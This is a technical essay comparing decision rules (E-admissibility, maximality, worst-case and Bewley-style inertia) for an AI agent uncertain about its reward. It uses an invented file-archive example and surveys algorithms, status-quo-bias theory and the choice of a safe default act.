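The worst-case rule can choose an act that E-admissibility forbids. In the archive without Compress, it chooses Leave, whose lowest score is 0 against −8 for the other two, but Leave is not E-admissible. The two rules are therefore not weaker and stronger versions of the same caution, and a designer who wants a cautious agent cannot use the worst-case rule and assume its choice will also be E-admissible.

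### The argument over coin tosses

The main objection to maximality comes from Levi, Seidenfeld and their co-authors. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues argue in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that comparing acts two at a time can fail to rule out an act that is never the best. In their first example, one bet pays 1 in one state and nothing in the other, a second bet does the reverse, and a third pays 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. All three bets are maximal, but the third doesn't have the highest expected payoff at any probability in that range.

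The third bet is worse than a fair coin toss between the other two, which has an expected payoff of 0.5 in both states. Troffaes makes the same point about bet 5. Someone who takes bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% can expect 2.4 whether the coin being bet on lands heads or tails, compared with 2.35 from bet 5. In the archive example, a coin toss between Delete and Duplicate has an expected score of 1 under each candidate, while Leave scores 0 under both.

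No such mixture can defeat an E-admissible act. At the weighting where the act is best, no available alternative scores higher. A mixture's expected score at that weighting is an average of the alternatives' scores, so it cannot be higher either.

Walley defended pairwise comparison. On his approach, as Troffaes describes it, a person strictly prefers one act to another when they would pay some positive price to swap the second for the first. An agent with the full weight set would not pay to swap Leave for Delete, because the swap loses 8 points under records kept. Nor would it pay to swap Leave for Duplicate. If these are the only alternatives, the agent prefers neither to Leave, so it can't cite a particular act as its reason for rejecting Leave. It would prefer the toss to Leave under every weighting in the set, but the toss is not available. If it were, maximality too would exclude Leave.

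This reply is weaker for a computer program than for a person in a thought experiment, because a program can nearly always generate a random number. The designer would have to explain why choosing at random was not one of the program's options.

A better reply is that the toss between Delete and Duplicate scores 1 under each candidate only on average, before the coin lands. Afterwards the agent has either deleted or duplicated the files, and either act scores −8 under one of the two candidates, a loss that Leave never risks. Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth its average, but the owners of a unique archive may reasonably care about how it turns out.

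In the archive, though, the agent may not need a coin, because it could delete half of the old files and duplicate the other half. If the scores add up file by file, deleting half gives (5, −4) and duplicating half gives (−4, 5), so the total is (1, 1) for certain. Both candidates rank this above Leave, which makes the objection to Leave convincing whatever one's view about randomisation. When the agent cannot divide the acts like this, as with a single irreplaceable file, the case against Leave is much weaker.

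An act can be sensible even if it is certainly not the best, which weakens a different argument for E-admissibility. That argument assumes that one of the weightings is correct but unknown, and rules out Leave because it would then certainly not be the best act. But if the right reward is either pure free space or pure records kept, Compress is certainly not the best act either, and many people would still choose it because it does fairly well either way. The reason to reject Leave is that a mixture does better under every candidate reward. No mixture of Delete and Duplicate does better than Compress under both rewards, because the mixture's two expected scores always add up to 2, and those of Compress add up to 3.

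### When the two rules agree

The rules always agree when only two acts are available. Each act then has a single rival, so if it does at least as well as that rival under some weighting, it does at least as well as every alternative under that weighting. This is why Leave is E-admissible when Delete is the only alternative, but not when Duplicate is also available.

The rules also agree when the agent can mix its acts freely and the weight set is convex and closed. Walley proved this, and Schervish and colleagues later proved a slightly more general version. When there are finitely many acts to mix, the result follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games.

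Suppose that an act *a* is not E-admissible, so that at every weighting some rival scores higher. Take the best rival's lead over *a* at each weighting, and let *m* be the smallest of these leads, which is above zero because the weight set is closed. Imagine a game in which one player picks a rival, another picks a weighting, and the first player wins the rival's lead over *a*. If the first player knows the weighting in advance, they can win at least *m*. By the minimax theorem, they can secure the same amount on average without knowing it, if they pick the rival at random with suitable probabilities. Those probabilities define a mixture that leads *a* by at least *m* at every weighting. The agent unanimously prefers this mixture to *a*, so *a* is not maximal either. For Leave in the three-act archive, *m* is 1, at *w* = 1/2, and the mixture is the fair toss between Delete and Duplicate.

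The proof shows why the conditions matter. If the weight set leaves out part of its boundary, the best rival's lead may shrink towards zero without reaching it, and there may be no mixture that is better throughout the set. Schervish and colleagues construct a case with three acts in which adding or removing one boundary point determines whether the third act is E-admissible. Maximality permits that act in both cases, even when mixtures are available. Designers will rarely meet this problem, because answers such as "at least 0.45" include the boundary. They are more likely to break the convexity condition by considering only pure candidates. As the table showed, E-admissibility then excludes Compress, although no mixture is better than Compress under both candidates.

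Jansen and colleagues remark that, with the set of all probabilities, every act that no alternative dominates is E-admissible. In the three-act archive, Leave is a counterexample. It is not E-admissible, but no alternative dominates it, because neither Delete nor Duplicate is better than Leave under both candidates. The remark holds if the menu includes the mixtures.

Allowing mixtures also adds new acts, some of which are not permitted. Jansen and colleagues prove that the E-admissible mixtures are those that combine acts tied for best at the same weighting. With Compress on the menu, Duplicate and Compress tie for best at *w* = 9/19, and Compress and Delete tie for best at *w* = 9/17. The agent may randomise within either pair, but it may not toss a coin between Delete and Duplicate, even though each is E-admissible alone. That toss has an expected score of 1 under both candidates. Taking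 Compress 95% of the time and Duplicate 5% of the time is better under both, with 1.5 under free space and 1.45 under records kept.

The choice between the rules can also be put in terms of axioms. Both satisfy some common conditions. Roughly, adding the same thing to every act makes no difference, and the agent rejects an act only if it is convinced that the menu contains something better by a positive margin, even if it cannot tell which act that is. Two further properties separate them:

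- Maximality is binary. An act is permitted from a menu exactly when it is permitted against each alternative taken alone.
- E-admissibility is mixing. If the agent would reject an act once mixtures of the available acts joined the menu, it already rejects the act without them.

Leave shows why the two properties conflict. It is permitted against Delete alone and against Duplicate alone, so a binary rule has to permit it when both are available. But the toss between Delete and Duplicate is better than Leave, so a mixing rule has to reject it. A rule of this kind can have both properties only if it uses a single weighting, which makes the agent's preferences complete.

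Jansen and colleagues propose a compromise between E-admissibility and maximality. Their rule allows an act to be compared with different rivals under different weightings, provided that these weightings are no further apart than a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of zero gives E-admissibility, and a large enough tolerance gives maximality. In the three-act archive, Leave does at least as well as Delete when *w* is at most 4/9, and at least as well as Duplicate when *w* is at least 5/9. Jansen and colleagues measure distance by adding up the changes in both weights, so the closest two such weightings are 2/9 (about 0.22) apart. Their rule therefore permits Leave at any tolerance of 2/9 or more.

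The compromise works better for probabilities than for rewards that lack a common unit. If the designer counts records in units a tenth as large, Leave is at least as good as Delete only if *w* is at most 8/9, and at least as good as Duplicate only if *w* is at least 25/27. The distance falls to about 0.07, so a tolerance of 0.1 now permits Leave, which it did not before. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid this problem when they use the full weight set, because changing the units shifts the weightings at which each act is best without changing which acts are permitted.

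### Computing the permitted set

With two candidates, one can find the permitted acts by drawing a few straight lines. With more, the usual tool is linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the candidates' weights, and the constraints describe the weight set. Standard software solves these problems quickly.

A first step that takes little computation is to remove acts by interval dominance. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, compute the lowest score of every act, take the highest of these as a threshold, and drop any act whose highest score is below it. This takes 2*n* − 1 linear programs for *n* acts. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) develops faster algorithms for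 this step. Every act it removes would fail both rules. In the four-act archive, the threshold is 1, the lowest score of Compress, and the step removes Leave.

To test for maximality, the agent takes each ordered pair of acts and finds the smallest lead the first has over the second at any weighting. If that lead is above zero, the second act is not maximal. This requires solving up to *n*² − *n* programs. With the full weight set, the agent doesn't need to solve any, because it can check whether one row of the score table is higher than another in every column.

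The agent can avoid most of the comparisons. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) uses the fact that any act that fails the test has a maximal act unanimously preferred to it, so the algorithm can drop an act once it fails and never compare anything with it again. Starting with an act that is certain to be maximal also helps. The agent can find one by fixing any weighting and taking the best act under it, which is E-admissible and therefore maximal. If the first act considered is the only maximal one, 2(*n* − 1) programs are enough.

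Testing an act for E-admissibility takes only one program, even though the test involves all the acts at once. The program searches the weight set for a weighting *w* that satisfies *S*(*a*, *w*) ≥ *S*(*b*, *w*) for every rival *b*. For Leave in the three-act archive, the constraints are 18*w* − 8 ≤ 0 and 10 − 18*w* ≤ 0. The first requires *w* to be at most 4/9 and the second at least 5/9, so no weighting satisfies both and Leave is not E-admissible.

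Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, turn this into a maximisation. They let the weights sum to a number *z* of at most 1 and look for the largest *z* that satisfies the constraints. The act is E-admissible exactly when this largest *z* is 1. For Leave it is 0, so Leave is not E-admissible. Kikuti and colleagues independently developed the one-program test and trace the underlying idea to earlier work by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli.

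For 50 acts, then, E-admissibility takes 50 programs and maximality up to 2,450, although each E-admissibility program has more constraints. Kikuti and colleagues give a small example with three states, which we can read as three candidate rewards:

| Act | First | Second | Third | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4.3 | 6.45 |
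| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The first candidate's weight lies between 0.1 and 0.35, the second's between 0.2 and 0.4, and the third's between 0.35 and 0.65. Interval dominance rules out only act 4, because its highest score is below 5, which act 3 scores at every weighting. Maximality also rules out act 5, because act 2 scores at least 0.05 more at every weighting. Acts 1, 2 and 3 are each best at some weighting, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit exactly these three.

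If the agent is also unsure what its acts will do, the program multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown weights, so it is no longer linear. An agent with a short list of forecasts, each with its own range of weightings, can avoid this by running the test once for each forecast. An act is E-admissible if it passes at least one of these tests.

### When the acts are policies

These methods assume that someone can list the acts. An agent that makes a series of decisions chooses between policies, which specify what to do in each state it may reach. With 30 states and two options in each, there are more than a billion policies, too many to solve a program for each.

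The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, in which the agent's action and the current state determine the chances of the next state and the reward. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) studies the case where the designer knows only that the reward function lies within a certain set. It calls a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in that set. This is E-admissibility if the policies are the acts and the set consists of the candidates and their blends. The name "nondominated" is a little misleading here, because Leave in the three-act archive fails this test even though neither of the other acts is better than it under both candidates.

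Regan and Boutilier find these policies with an algorithm adapted from planning problems in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. Such algorithms keep a list of policies and look for a reward function, called a witness, under which some other policy does better than every policy on the list. They add the best policy for that reward function and repeat the search until no witness remains. Ordinary planning methods can find the best policy for a given reward function without checking every policy.

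The archive is small enough to follow a simple version by hand. The agent starts a list with the best acts for the two pure candidates, Delete at *w* = 1 and Duplicate at *w* = 0. These score the same at *w* = 1/2, so it looks for the best act there and finds Compress, which scores 1.5 against their 1. Adding Compress to the list creates two new crossing points, at 9/19 and 9/17. No act scores higher than those on the list at either point, so the search ends. Checking the crossing points is enough because every score is a straight line in *w*. If a new act scored higher than every act on the list somewhere between two neighbouring crossing points, it would also do so at one of them.

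This works well when few policies are optimal for at least one reward in the set. Regan and Boutilier (2010) reported that using a small subset of the nondominated policies could greatly speed up planning with minimax regret, a rule that limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy under any reward, and still give a close approximation. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2011), they wrote that the full set is generally too large to offer this advantage. They proposed adding and removing policies while the system questions its user about the reward, and gave an algorithm that can be stopped at any time, with a bound on its error.

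An approximate list is more useful for choosing a good policy than for deciding which policies are permitted. If, at every weighting, the list contains a policy within 0.1 points of the best, an agent that sticks to the list gives up very little. But a policy missing from the list may still be E-admissible, so the agent cannot conclude that it is forbidden.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error with several rewards at once, uses two related sets. A convex coverage set contains at least one best policy for every weighting. A Pareto coverage set contains, for every possible policy, one that does at least as well under every reward. With the full weight set, the convex set corresponds to E-admissibility and the Pareto set to maximality, except that both may leave out policies that only tie with others. In the three-act archive, the convex coverage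 set is Delete and Duplicate, and the Pareto coverage set also includes Leave. If the agent may choose between policies at random, the convex coverage set is enough, because for any policy left out, some mixture of the policies in the set does at least as well under every reward.

For large problems, researchers often train a single neural network that takes the weighting as an input and produces a policy for it. This avoids storing a long list of policies, but the network's policy is not guaranteed to be the best one for that weighting. The agent can also miss policies by trying too few weightings. In the archive, an agent that tried only *w* = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would find Delete and Duplicate but not Compress.

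## Inertia and the requirement that every candidate approve

Maximality and E-admissibility permit Delete because it is the best act at some weightings, even though it scores −8 on records kept. Under inertia, with Leave as the default, the agent may switch to Delete only if Delete scores higher than Leave at every weighting, and Delete does not score higher at *w* = 0.

Here, a candidate approves of an act if it scores the act above the default. Maximality and E-admissibility have no default to compare acts with, so neither can be equivalent to the rule "act only when every candidate approves". Inertia can be equivalent to that rule, but only under certain conditions.

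### When inertia is a veto rule

Inertia and the veto rule allow exactly the same moves if three things hold:

- Both rules use the same default, and it stays fixed.
- The agent has the full weight set.
- Both rules ask for a strict improvement.

With the full weight set, inertia requires every candidate to approve a change because, as proved earlier, one act scores higher than another under every weighting exactly when it scores higher under every candidate. If the designer narrows the weight set, the agent can move from Leave to Delete under inertia, as it does when *w* lies between 0.45 and 0.6.

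The third condition matters more than it seems to. Suppose a third candidate fits the training examples but gives points only for merging damaged copies, and it scores all four acts in the archive at 0. If every candidate has to score the new act strictly higher, this candidate blocks every move, including the move to Compress. For any given decision, a long list of candidates will probably contain several that score every option the same.

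A weaker condition avoids this. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva 2008) has the agent leave the status quo for an act that does at least as well under every probability distribution in the set and better under at least one. If the set includes every weighting of the candidate rewards, this means that no candidate scores the act lower than the default and at least one scores it higher. Compress passes, since the neutral candidate no longer blocks it. The borderline act that scores (0, 5) also passes, so the weaker condition leaves no margin for a small mistake in the first score. The weaker condition still seems better for most uses, because the strict one can block an act that no candidate scores below the default.

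With the original two candidates, the strict rule gives these results:

| Default | Acts that both candidates score higher | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave | Compress | Compress |
| Delete | None | Delete |
| Duplicate | None | Duplicate |
| Compress | None | Compress |

When Leave is the default, the agent switches only to Compress. If a scheduled clean-up makes Delete the default, the agent goes on deleting. Compress would be 9 points better under records kept but 8 points worse under free space, so the veto rule prevents the change. The agent therefore follows the rule perfectly while carrying out an act that scores −8 under records kept. The rule requires every candidate to approve a departure from the default, so a single veto can prevent the agent from stopping something harmful just as easily as from starting it.

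Inertia alone would also let the agent stay at Leave when Compress is available, because it only restricts moves away from the default. Bewley therefore pairs it with maximality, which rules out Leave in that case. With a finite list of acts, the two requirements never conflict. If some act is unanimously preferred to the default, then some maximal act is too, because unanimous preference is transitive.

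Inertia and E-admissibility can conflict. In the archive without Compress, E-admissibility forbids Leave, while inertia forbids moving from Leave to Delete or Duplicate. If the agent cannot randomise, no act satisfies both rules.

### Bewley's three versions

The usual theory of planning does not supply a default. In that theory, a person chooses one plan at the start of life that covers everything that may happen, and it is hard to say what the status quo would be. Bewley gives three answers.

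In the first version, the agent is following a plan when an option appears that it had given probability zero. It changes its plan only if it unanimously prefers a new plan to the old one in the new situation. The old plan is the default, provided the agent can still carry it out, and after each change the new plan becomes the default.

Inertia differs from a veto rule that always compares options with the same act. Suppose the archive agent has moved from Leave to Compress, and then a second format becomes available that scores (5, 0.5). Both candidates score it above Leave, so a veto rule fixed on Leave would allow it. Inertia would not, because the candidate Records kept scores it below Compress. If the default changes only to acts that every candidate scores above the current default, it never becomes more permissive than the original, because any candidate that scores an act above Compress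 also scores it above Leave.

The second version lets the agent anticipate new options. At each date a new batch of actions becomes available, including the action of ignoring the batch, which has a payoff of zero. Payoffs add up across batches. A plan has the inertia property if it uses a new batch only when doing so is better than ignoring it under every distribution the agent considers possible.

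Sometimes every plan with this property is worse than some other plan. Suppose the archive agent knows that it can delete half the old files on Monday, which scores (5, −4), and duplicate the other half on Tuesday, which scores (−4, 5). Whatever the agent did on Monday, duplicating on Tuesday is worse than refusing under free space, so an agent following a plan with the inertia property refuses. Since it will refuse on Tuesday, deleting on Monday is worse than doing nothing under records kept, so it refuses that too. It scores (0, 0), while accepting both offers would have scored (1, 1).

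Bewley's Theorem 3 excludes such cases by assuming a form of independence. Whichever distributions the agent treats as possible for the separate batches, its set must contain a joint distribution that combines them and makes the batches independent. The theorem also makes a technical assumption that, for any two final states, some course of action has a different payoff in each. Under these assumptions, at least one plan has the inertia property and is such that no other plan is better under every distribution.

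The proof constructs the plan batch by batch. The agent refuses a batch if no way of using it is unanimously preferred to refusing. Otherwise it uses the batch in some undominated way that it unanimously prefers to refusing. For each batch, there is a distribution under which this choice is best. By independence, these distributions combine into a single one under which the whole plan is best, so no other plan can be better under every distribution.

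The independence assumption is hard to meet when the unknown is a reward. If free space is the right reward on Monday, it is still the right reward on Tuesday, so the two offers depend on the same unknown. The assumption would hold if Monday's and Tuesday's decisions had separate weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, that could vary independently. Accepting both offers would then score −8 at *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1, so refusing both would be a reasonable plan. An agent with two unrelated tasks, each with its own ambiguity, might come close to meeting the assumption. The archive agent does not, so Theorem 3 does not guarantee that it can follow inertia without loss.

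The third version is looser, and Bewley recommends it for applications. Nobody can plan for everything, and he thinks powerful computers would not help, because the limit is imagination. If the agent has not planned how to respond to a new option, it uses that option only if doing so is an improvement as judged when it learns of the option. In a more formal sketch, the agent works with a simplified model of its situation and a rule of thumb that turns each such model into a plan. When the model changes, the agent keeps the rule of thumb as long as the resulting plan is undominated. Otherwise it adopts a rule whose plan is better under every distribution. He admits that this does not always work out well, and gives an insurance example in which ignoring an unlikely option leads to a worse plan.

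### The case for inertia

Bewley grants that rationality permits inertia but does not require it. A person who moved from the initial position to an incomparable option would be just as rational. His arguments for adopting inertia anyway are modest. Without it, choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary. It stops a run of surprise offers from leading a person round in a circle. It also saves effort and "can simplify life", because the person changes plans less often and can dismiss many new options.

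The economic puzzles that motivated inertia give a designer no reason to build it into a machine. Inertia would still save the agent effort and keep it from cycling among options, but neither benefit shows that the agent should stay with a bad default. The case for building it in depends mostly on whether the default is tolerable.

### When the agent stays put

A random choice between acts can be unanimously preferred to the default even if none of those acts is. Random plans count as plans in Bewley's theory, so inertia applies to them too. One example is a fair toss between Delete and Duplicate in the archive without Compress, which has expected scores of (1, 1). Maximality then rules out Leave and inertia allows the toss, so the agent abandons Leave for a gamble in which each outcome scores −8 under one of the candidates.

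If the agent can randomise freely over a finite list of acts and has the full weight set, it stays with its default exactly when the default is E-admissible.

If the default is E-admissible, the agent stays, because no mixture can defeat an E-admissible act, as the previous section showed.

The other direction follows from the earlier minimax argument, but it also has a geometric proof. In this proof, each act is a point whose coordinates are its scores under the candidates. The available mixtures form a convex set *C*, which contains the default *d*. The set *K* of all points higher than *d* in every coordinate is also convex. If the agent keeps the default, *C* and *K* do not overlap.

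By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface can divide two convex sets that do not overlap. So there are numbers *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, one for each candidate and not all zero, such that the sum of *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is at least as large for any point *x* in *K* as for any point in *C*. None of these numbers can be negative, because *K* extends upwards without limit in every coordinate, and a negative *v*ᵢ would let the sum fall without limit. Dividing them by their total therefore gives a weighting. *K* contains points arbitrarily close to *d*, so *d* scores at least as high under this weighting as every point in *C*. The default is therefore best under this weighting, which makes it E-admissible.

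Bewley uses the same kind of argument in the proof of Theorem 3, to find a distribution under which each batch's choice is best.

One can plot the archive options with free space on the horizontal axis and records kept on the vertical axis. Leave is at the origin, and the mixtures of Delete and Duplicate lie on a straight line where the two scores add up to 2. Mixtures that pick Delete with a probability between 4/9 and 5/9 lie above and to the right of the origin, so they score higher than Leave on both axes. With losses of 12 instead of 8, the line would pass below the origin and the agent would stay at Leave.

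The theorem also removes the conflict between inertia and E-admissibility. An agent that can randomise keeps its default only if E-admissibility permits that default. If it moves, it can always move to a mixture that E-admissibility permits.

The same kind of gamble can occur when Compress is available. A lottery that gives Compress with probability 90% and Delete with probability 10% has expected scores of 2.8 and 0.1 under the two candidates. Both scores are above Leave's 0, and no other mixture is better under both candidates, so the agent may choose this lottery despite the 10% chance of deleting the files.

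### Requiring approval of each act

A designer who does not want such gambles can make the agent check each act that a lottery might select. Every such act must score at least as high as the default under every candidate, and at least one must be a real improvement. If every act had to score strictly higher, the agent could not toss a coin between Compress and Leave, because Leave is the default. The fair toss between Delete and Duplicate fails the check, so the agent stays at Leave.

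The drawback is that the agent turns down options that every candidate favours on average. If it looks after 100 archives like this one and checks each separately, it leaves them all alone. Deleting the old files in 50 archives and duplicating them in the other 50 would have gained 100 points under each candidate, with no randomness. If the check treats the whole batch as one act, the agent is allowed to do this. It is less clear that it should, especially if the archives have different owners and 50 of them lose their only copies. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as one act, because the scores do not determine it.

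The check should also apply to acts, not to each of their possible results. Suppose Compress has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the files. That result would be worse than Leave under records kept, so a rule that required approval of every possible result would block Compress, along with almost everything else. But if the check applies only to acts, an agent could still randomize between deleting and duplicating by adopting the single act "delete if tomorrow's noon temperature is an even number, and otherwise duplicate". The designer would have to classify this act as a lottery, and some cases will be harder to classify.

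A milder remedy is to add another candidate reward, which scores each act at its smallest gain over the default under the original candidates. In the archive, the new candidate gives Leave 0, Delete −8, Duplicate −8 and Compress 1. It also fits the training examples, since every merge was a gain under both original rewards. The fair toss scores −8 under the new candidate and fails. A lottery with a 5% chance of Delete and a 95% chance of Compress still passes, with an expected score of 0.55. This remedy still judges lotteries by their expected scores, but the smallest gain is meaningful only if the candidates measure reward in the same unit.

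A stricter comparison with the status quo doesn't necessarily help. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022) study a rule that accepts a new act only if its worst case is better than the status quo's best case. The rule is meant to describe people who know the range of results an act can have but cannot compare two acts state by state. The fair toss passes even this test, because its lowest expected score is 1 and Leave's highest is 0.

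The rule that Echenique and colleagues study is stricter than inertia only when the default's scores vary across candidates. Suppose the default is Compress, which scores (2, 1), and another format scores (3, 1.5). Inertia lets the agent switch, but the stricter rule does not, because the new format's lowest score, 1.5, is below Compress's highest, 2. An agent with the full table of scores can easily compare acts candidate by candidate, so it has little reason to reject an act that scores higher under every candidate.

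### Inertia and the worst-case rule

The worst-case rule picks the act whose lowest score is highest, and that act may score below the default under some candidate. The rule therefore doesn't give every candidate a veto, though people sometimes describe it that way. If Delete is the default, for example, the rule moves the agent to Compress, even though Compress scores 8 points lower than Delete under the free-space candidate.

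The problem can also arise when Leave is the default. Suppose records kept counts all the records on the disk, not just the change in their number, which adds 12 points to every score in its column. Leave now scores (0, 12), Delete (10, 4), Duplicate (−8, 22) and Compress (2, 13). The lowest scores are 0, 4, −8 and 2, so the worst-case rule chooses Delete, even though Delete still scores 8 points below Leave on records kept. Inertia depends only on differences from the default, so an agent that follows it still moves to Compress.

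The designer can repair the worst-case rule by measuring each act's gain over the default under every candidate, then choosing the act whose lowest gain is highest. The default's own gain is always 0, so the chosen act cannot score below the default under any candidate. Like inertia, the repaired rule needs a default.

The worst-case rule also narrows the choice more than inertia does. Bewley points out that two people with the same worst-case preferences will choose the same option from a typical menu. Two people with the same incomplete preferences who follow inertia may choose different improvements on the status quo, and neither will then want to switch to the other's.

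### From status quo bias to incomplete preferences

Bewley starts with incomplete preferences, adds inertia, and derives how people behave. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) works in the opposite direction, starting from what people choose. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) develops this approach further.

The behaviour that inertia is meant to explain is well documented. In an experiment that Knetsch reported in 1989, about half of the participants picked the first of two goods when they had a free choice. When the experimenters gave participants that good at the start and offered to exchange it for the other, around 90% kept it.

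Masatlioglu and Ok look at how an agent chooses from each menu, with each option in turn as the status quo and also with no status quo. For a finite set of options they use three axioms, roughly as follows:

- As long as the status quo stays the same, choices from different menus are consistent with each other. If the agent would choose an option from a large menu, it would also choose it from a smaller menu that contains it.
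- If the agent would leave its status quo for some option, it would choose only that option if that option were the status quo. In a choice between the two alone, it would also choose only that option if there were no status quo.
- A status quo that the agent would always be willing to give up makes no difference to the final choice. Their example is someone choosing between jobs in Boston and San Diego whose default is to decline both and become homeless.

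They prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when one can describe its choices with a list of criteria, as follows. The agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is at least as good on every criterion, and among such options it picks the one with the highest total score. With no status quo, it picks the option with the highest total from all those available. No two options have the same scores on all the criteria, so any option the agent moves to is strictly better than the status quo on at least one. This is the weaker version of the veto rule, where the criteria correspond to the candidate rewards.

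The representation depends mostly on the second axiom. With a weaker one, Masatlioglu and Ok get only a set of acceptable moves from each status quo, and these sets need not be consistent with each other. The agent might be willing to leave *x* only for *y* but, once at *y*, consider any option. The stronger axiom makes the acceptable moves transitive, which allows a list of criteria to represent them.

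Ortoleva uses the same approach for acts with uncertain results and obtains a set of probability distributions instead of a list of criteria. He also discusses an experiment in which Roca and colleagues (2006) gave people a bet with unknown odds and offered to exchange it for one with known odds. People tended to keep the bet they had. Since people usually avoid unknown odds, this is some evidence that staying with the default and avoiding uncertainty are separate tendencies. An agent that keeps deleting files because deletion is its default is staying with the default without avoiding uncertainty.

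This approach suggests a way to test an agent by observing its choices. Engineers could start the archive agent at Leave and offer it Delete, then start it at Delete and offer it Leave. If it stays both times, and still stays when they slightly improve the alternative, it is not indifferent between the two.

However, such behaviour doesn't prove that the agent has several candidate rewards. Suppose an agent has a single reward, under which three acts are worth 0, 2 and 4, and it subtracts 3 points for any change. It moves from the first act only to the third, and it stays where it is if it starts at the second or third. An agent that changes acts only when two made-up criteria both favour the change would make the same choices if the criteria scored the acts (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 5). To tell the two agents apart, the engineers would have to look at how each one computes its scores.

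## Choosing the default act

Under inertia, the agent leaves its default only for an act that it unanimously prefers. The default therefore determines both what the agent does when no such act exists and how much the rule guarantees. If the agent has the full weight set and the true reward is one of the listed candidates or a blend of them, any act it moves to scores higher than the default under the true reward. If the default scores 0, these moves do no harm. If it scores −100, the agent can end up at −99 without breaking the rule.

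If the true reward is missing from the list, the agent can move to something worse than the default, as when it compresses files that the owners' software then cannot open. An agent that stays with the default gets the default's true score, whatever that is. So the default should be tolerable even under rewards that nobody thought to list. The table of scores covers only the listed candidates, so the designer has to judge this from experience with the default.

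### What inertia needs from a default

The default act has to be tolerable, and the agent has to be able to identify it, carry it out at any time, and predict its effects.

"Do nothing" often fails to identify a single act. If a clean-up job is running in the archive, doing nothing could mean letting it run or stopping it so that the files stay as they are. Having an idle agent is also different from having no agent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the mere presence of an agent can influence its surroundings. Owners who know that an agent looks after their archive may stop making their own backups, so the archive may be worse off with an idle agent than with none.

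The default also has to remain available. In Ortoleva's theory of status quo bias, the status quo must always be feasible, since otherwise nobody could choose to keep it. Leave meets this condition only while there is room on the disk. Once the disk is full and each new file overwrites an old one, the agent can no longer keep the archive as it is.

An unpredictable default is hard to leave. Suppose the clean-up job deletes some fraction *p* of the old files and the agent cannot find out what *p* is. If the scores are proportional, the job scores 10*p* under free space and −8*p* under records kept. Compress scores 2 under free space, where it beats the job only if *p* is below 1/5. If the agent switches only to an act that is better at every possible *p*, that act must score more than 10 under free space and more than 0 under records kept. None of the archive's acts does, so the agent keeps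 running the job. The stricter rule that Echenique and colleagues study has a similar effect, because a default with a wider range of scores is incomparable with more acts.

A designer who is unsure which of two defaults to choose cannot use both. If an act had to beat both Leave and Delete under every candidate, it would again need rewards of more than 10 and more than 0. No act meets this requirement, but the agent must still choose one.

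### What a harmful default does

Suppose the owners set up the clean-up job when every old file had a second copy. Now many have no second copy, and the job deletes those too. As the previous section showed, an agent whose default is Delete keeps deleting them.

Under the strict rule, the agent cannot even pause the job. If the job takes ten nights to work through the files, each night scores (1, −0.8), so skipping a night loses 1 point under free space. The agent could pause only if the space had no value until later. Pausing would then make no difference under free space, and the weaker form of the rule, which accepts ties, would allow it.

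A harmful default can also make the agent too permissive. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash at any moment. Suppose the car's controller has one candidate reward for the passengers and another for other road users, with these invented scores:

| Act | Passengers | Other road users |
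| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the controls still | −100 | −100 |
| Follow the road | 0 | 0 |
| Cut across the verge | 5 | −60 |

If the default is to hold the controls still, both other acts pass, because they score higher than the default under both candidates. Maximality doesn't exclude either, since each is better than the other under one candidate. The controller may therefore cut across the verge, causing a loss of 60 to other road users. Cutting across fails if the default is to follow the road, because it scores lower than the default under one candidate.

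If the default is worse than every other act under every candidate reward function, the agent is as free to choose as it would be without a default. Masatlioglu and Ok give the example of a jobseeker whose default is homelessness.

The obvious fix for the car is to make "follow the road" the default. Lindner and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge to write a policy known to be safe, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. They regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

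### The world at the start and the world without the agent

Research on side effects compares possible baselines in the most detail. A side effect is damage that an agent does because its reward function leaves out what it damages. One remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, in proportion to how far the world has moved from a baseline state. Unlike inertia, this method lets a large enough reward outweigh the penalty, so no candidate reward function can block an act by itself. The baseline also differs from inertia's default act because it is only a state for comparison, which the agent may be unable to bring about.

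The usual reason for staying close to a baseline is that the world is already arranged fairly well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that a random change is therefore more likely to be very bad than very good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give three reasons why the world suits us: people have improved it, they continue to improve it, and human preferences, such as our liking for oxygen, evolved to fit it. These are good reasons for caution about large, blind changes, but they are weaker as a defence of any particular default, since a default such as a clean-up job can be badly configured even if the world as a whole is arranged well.

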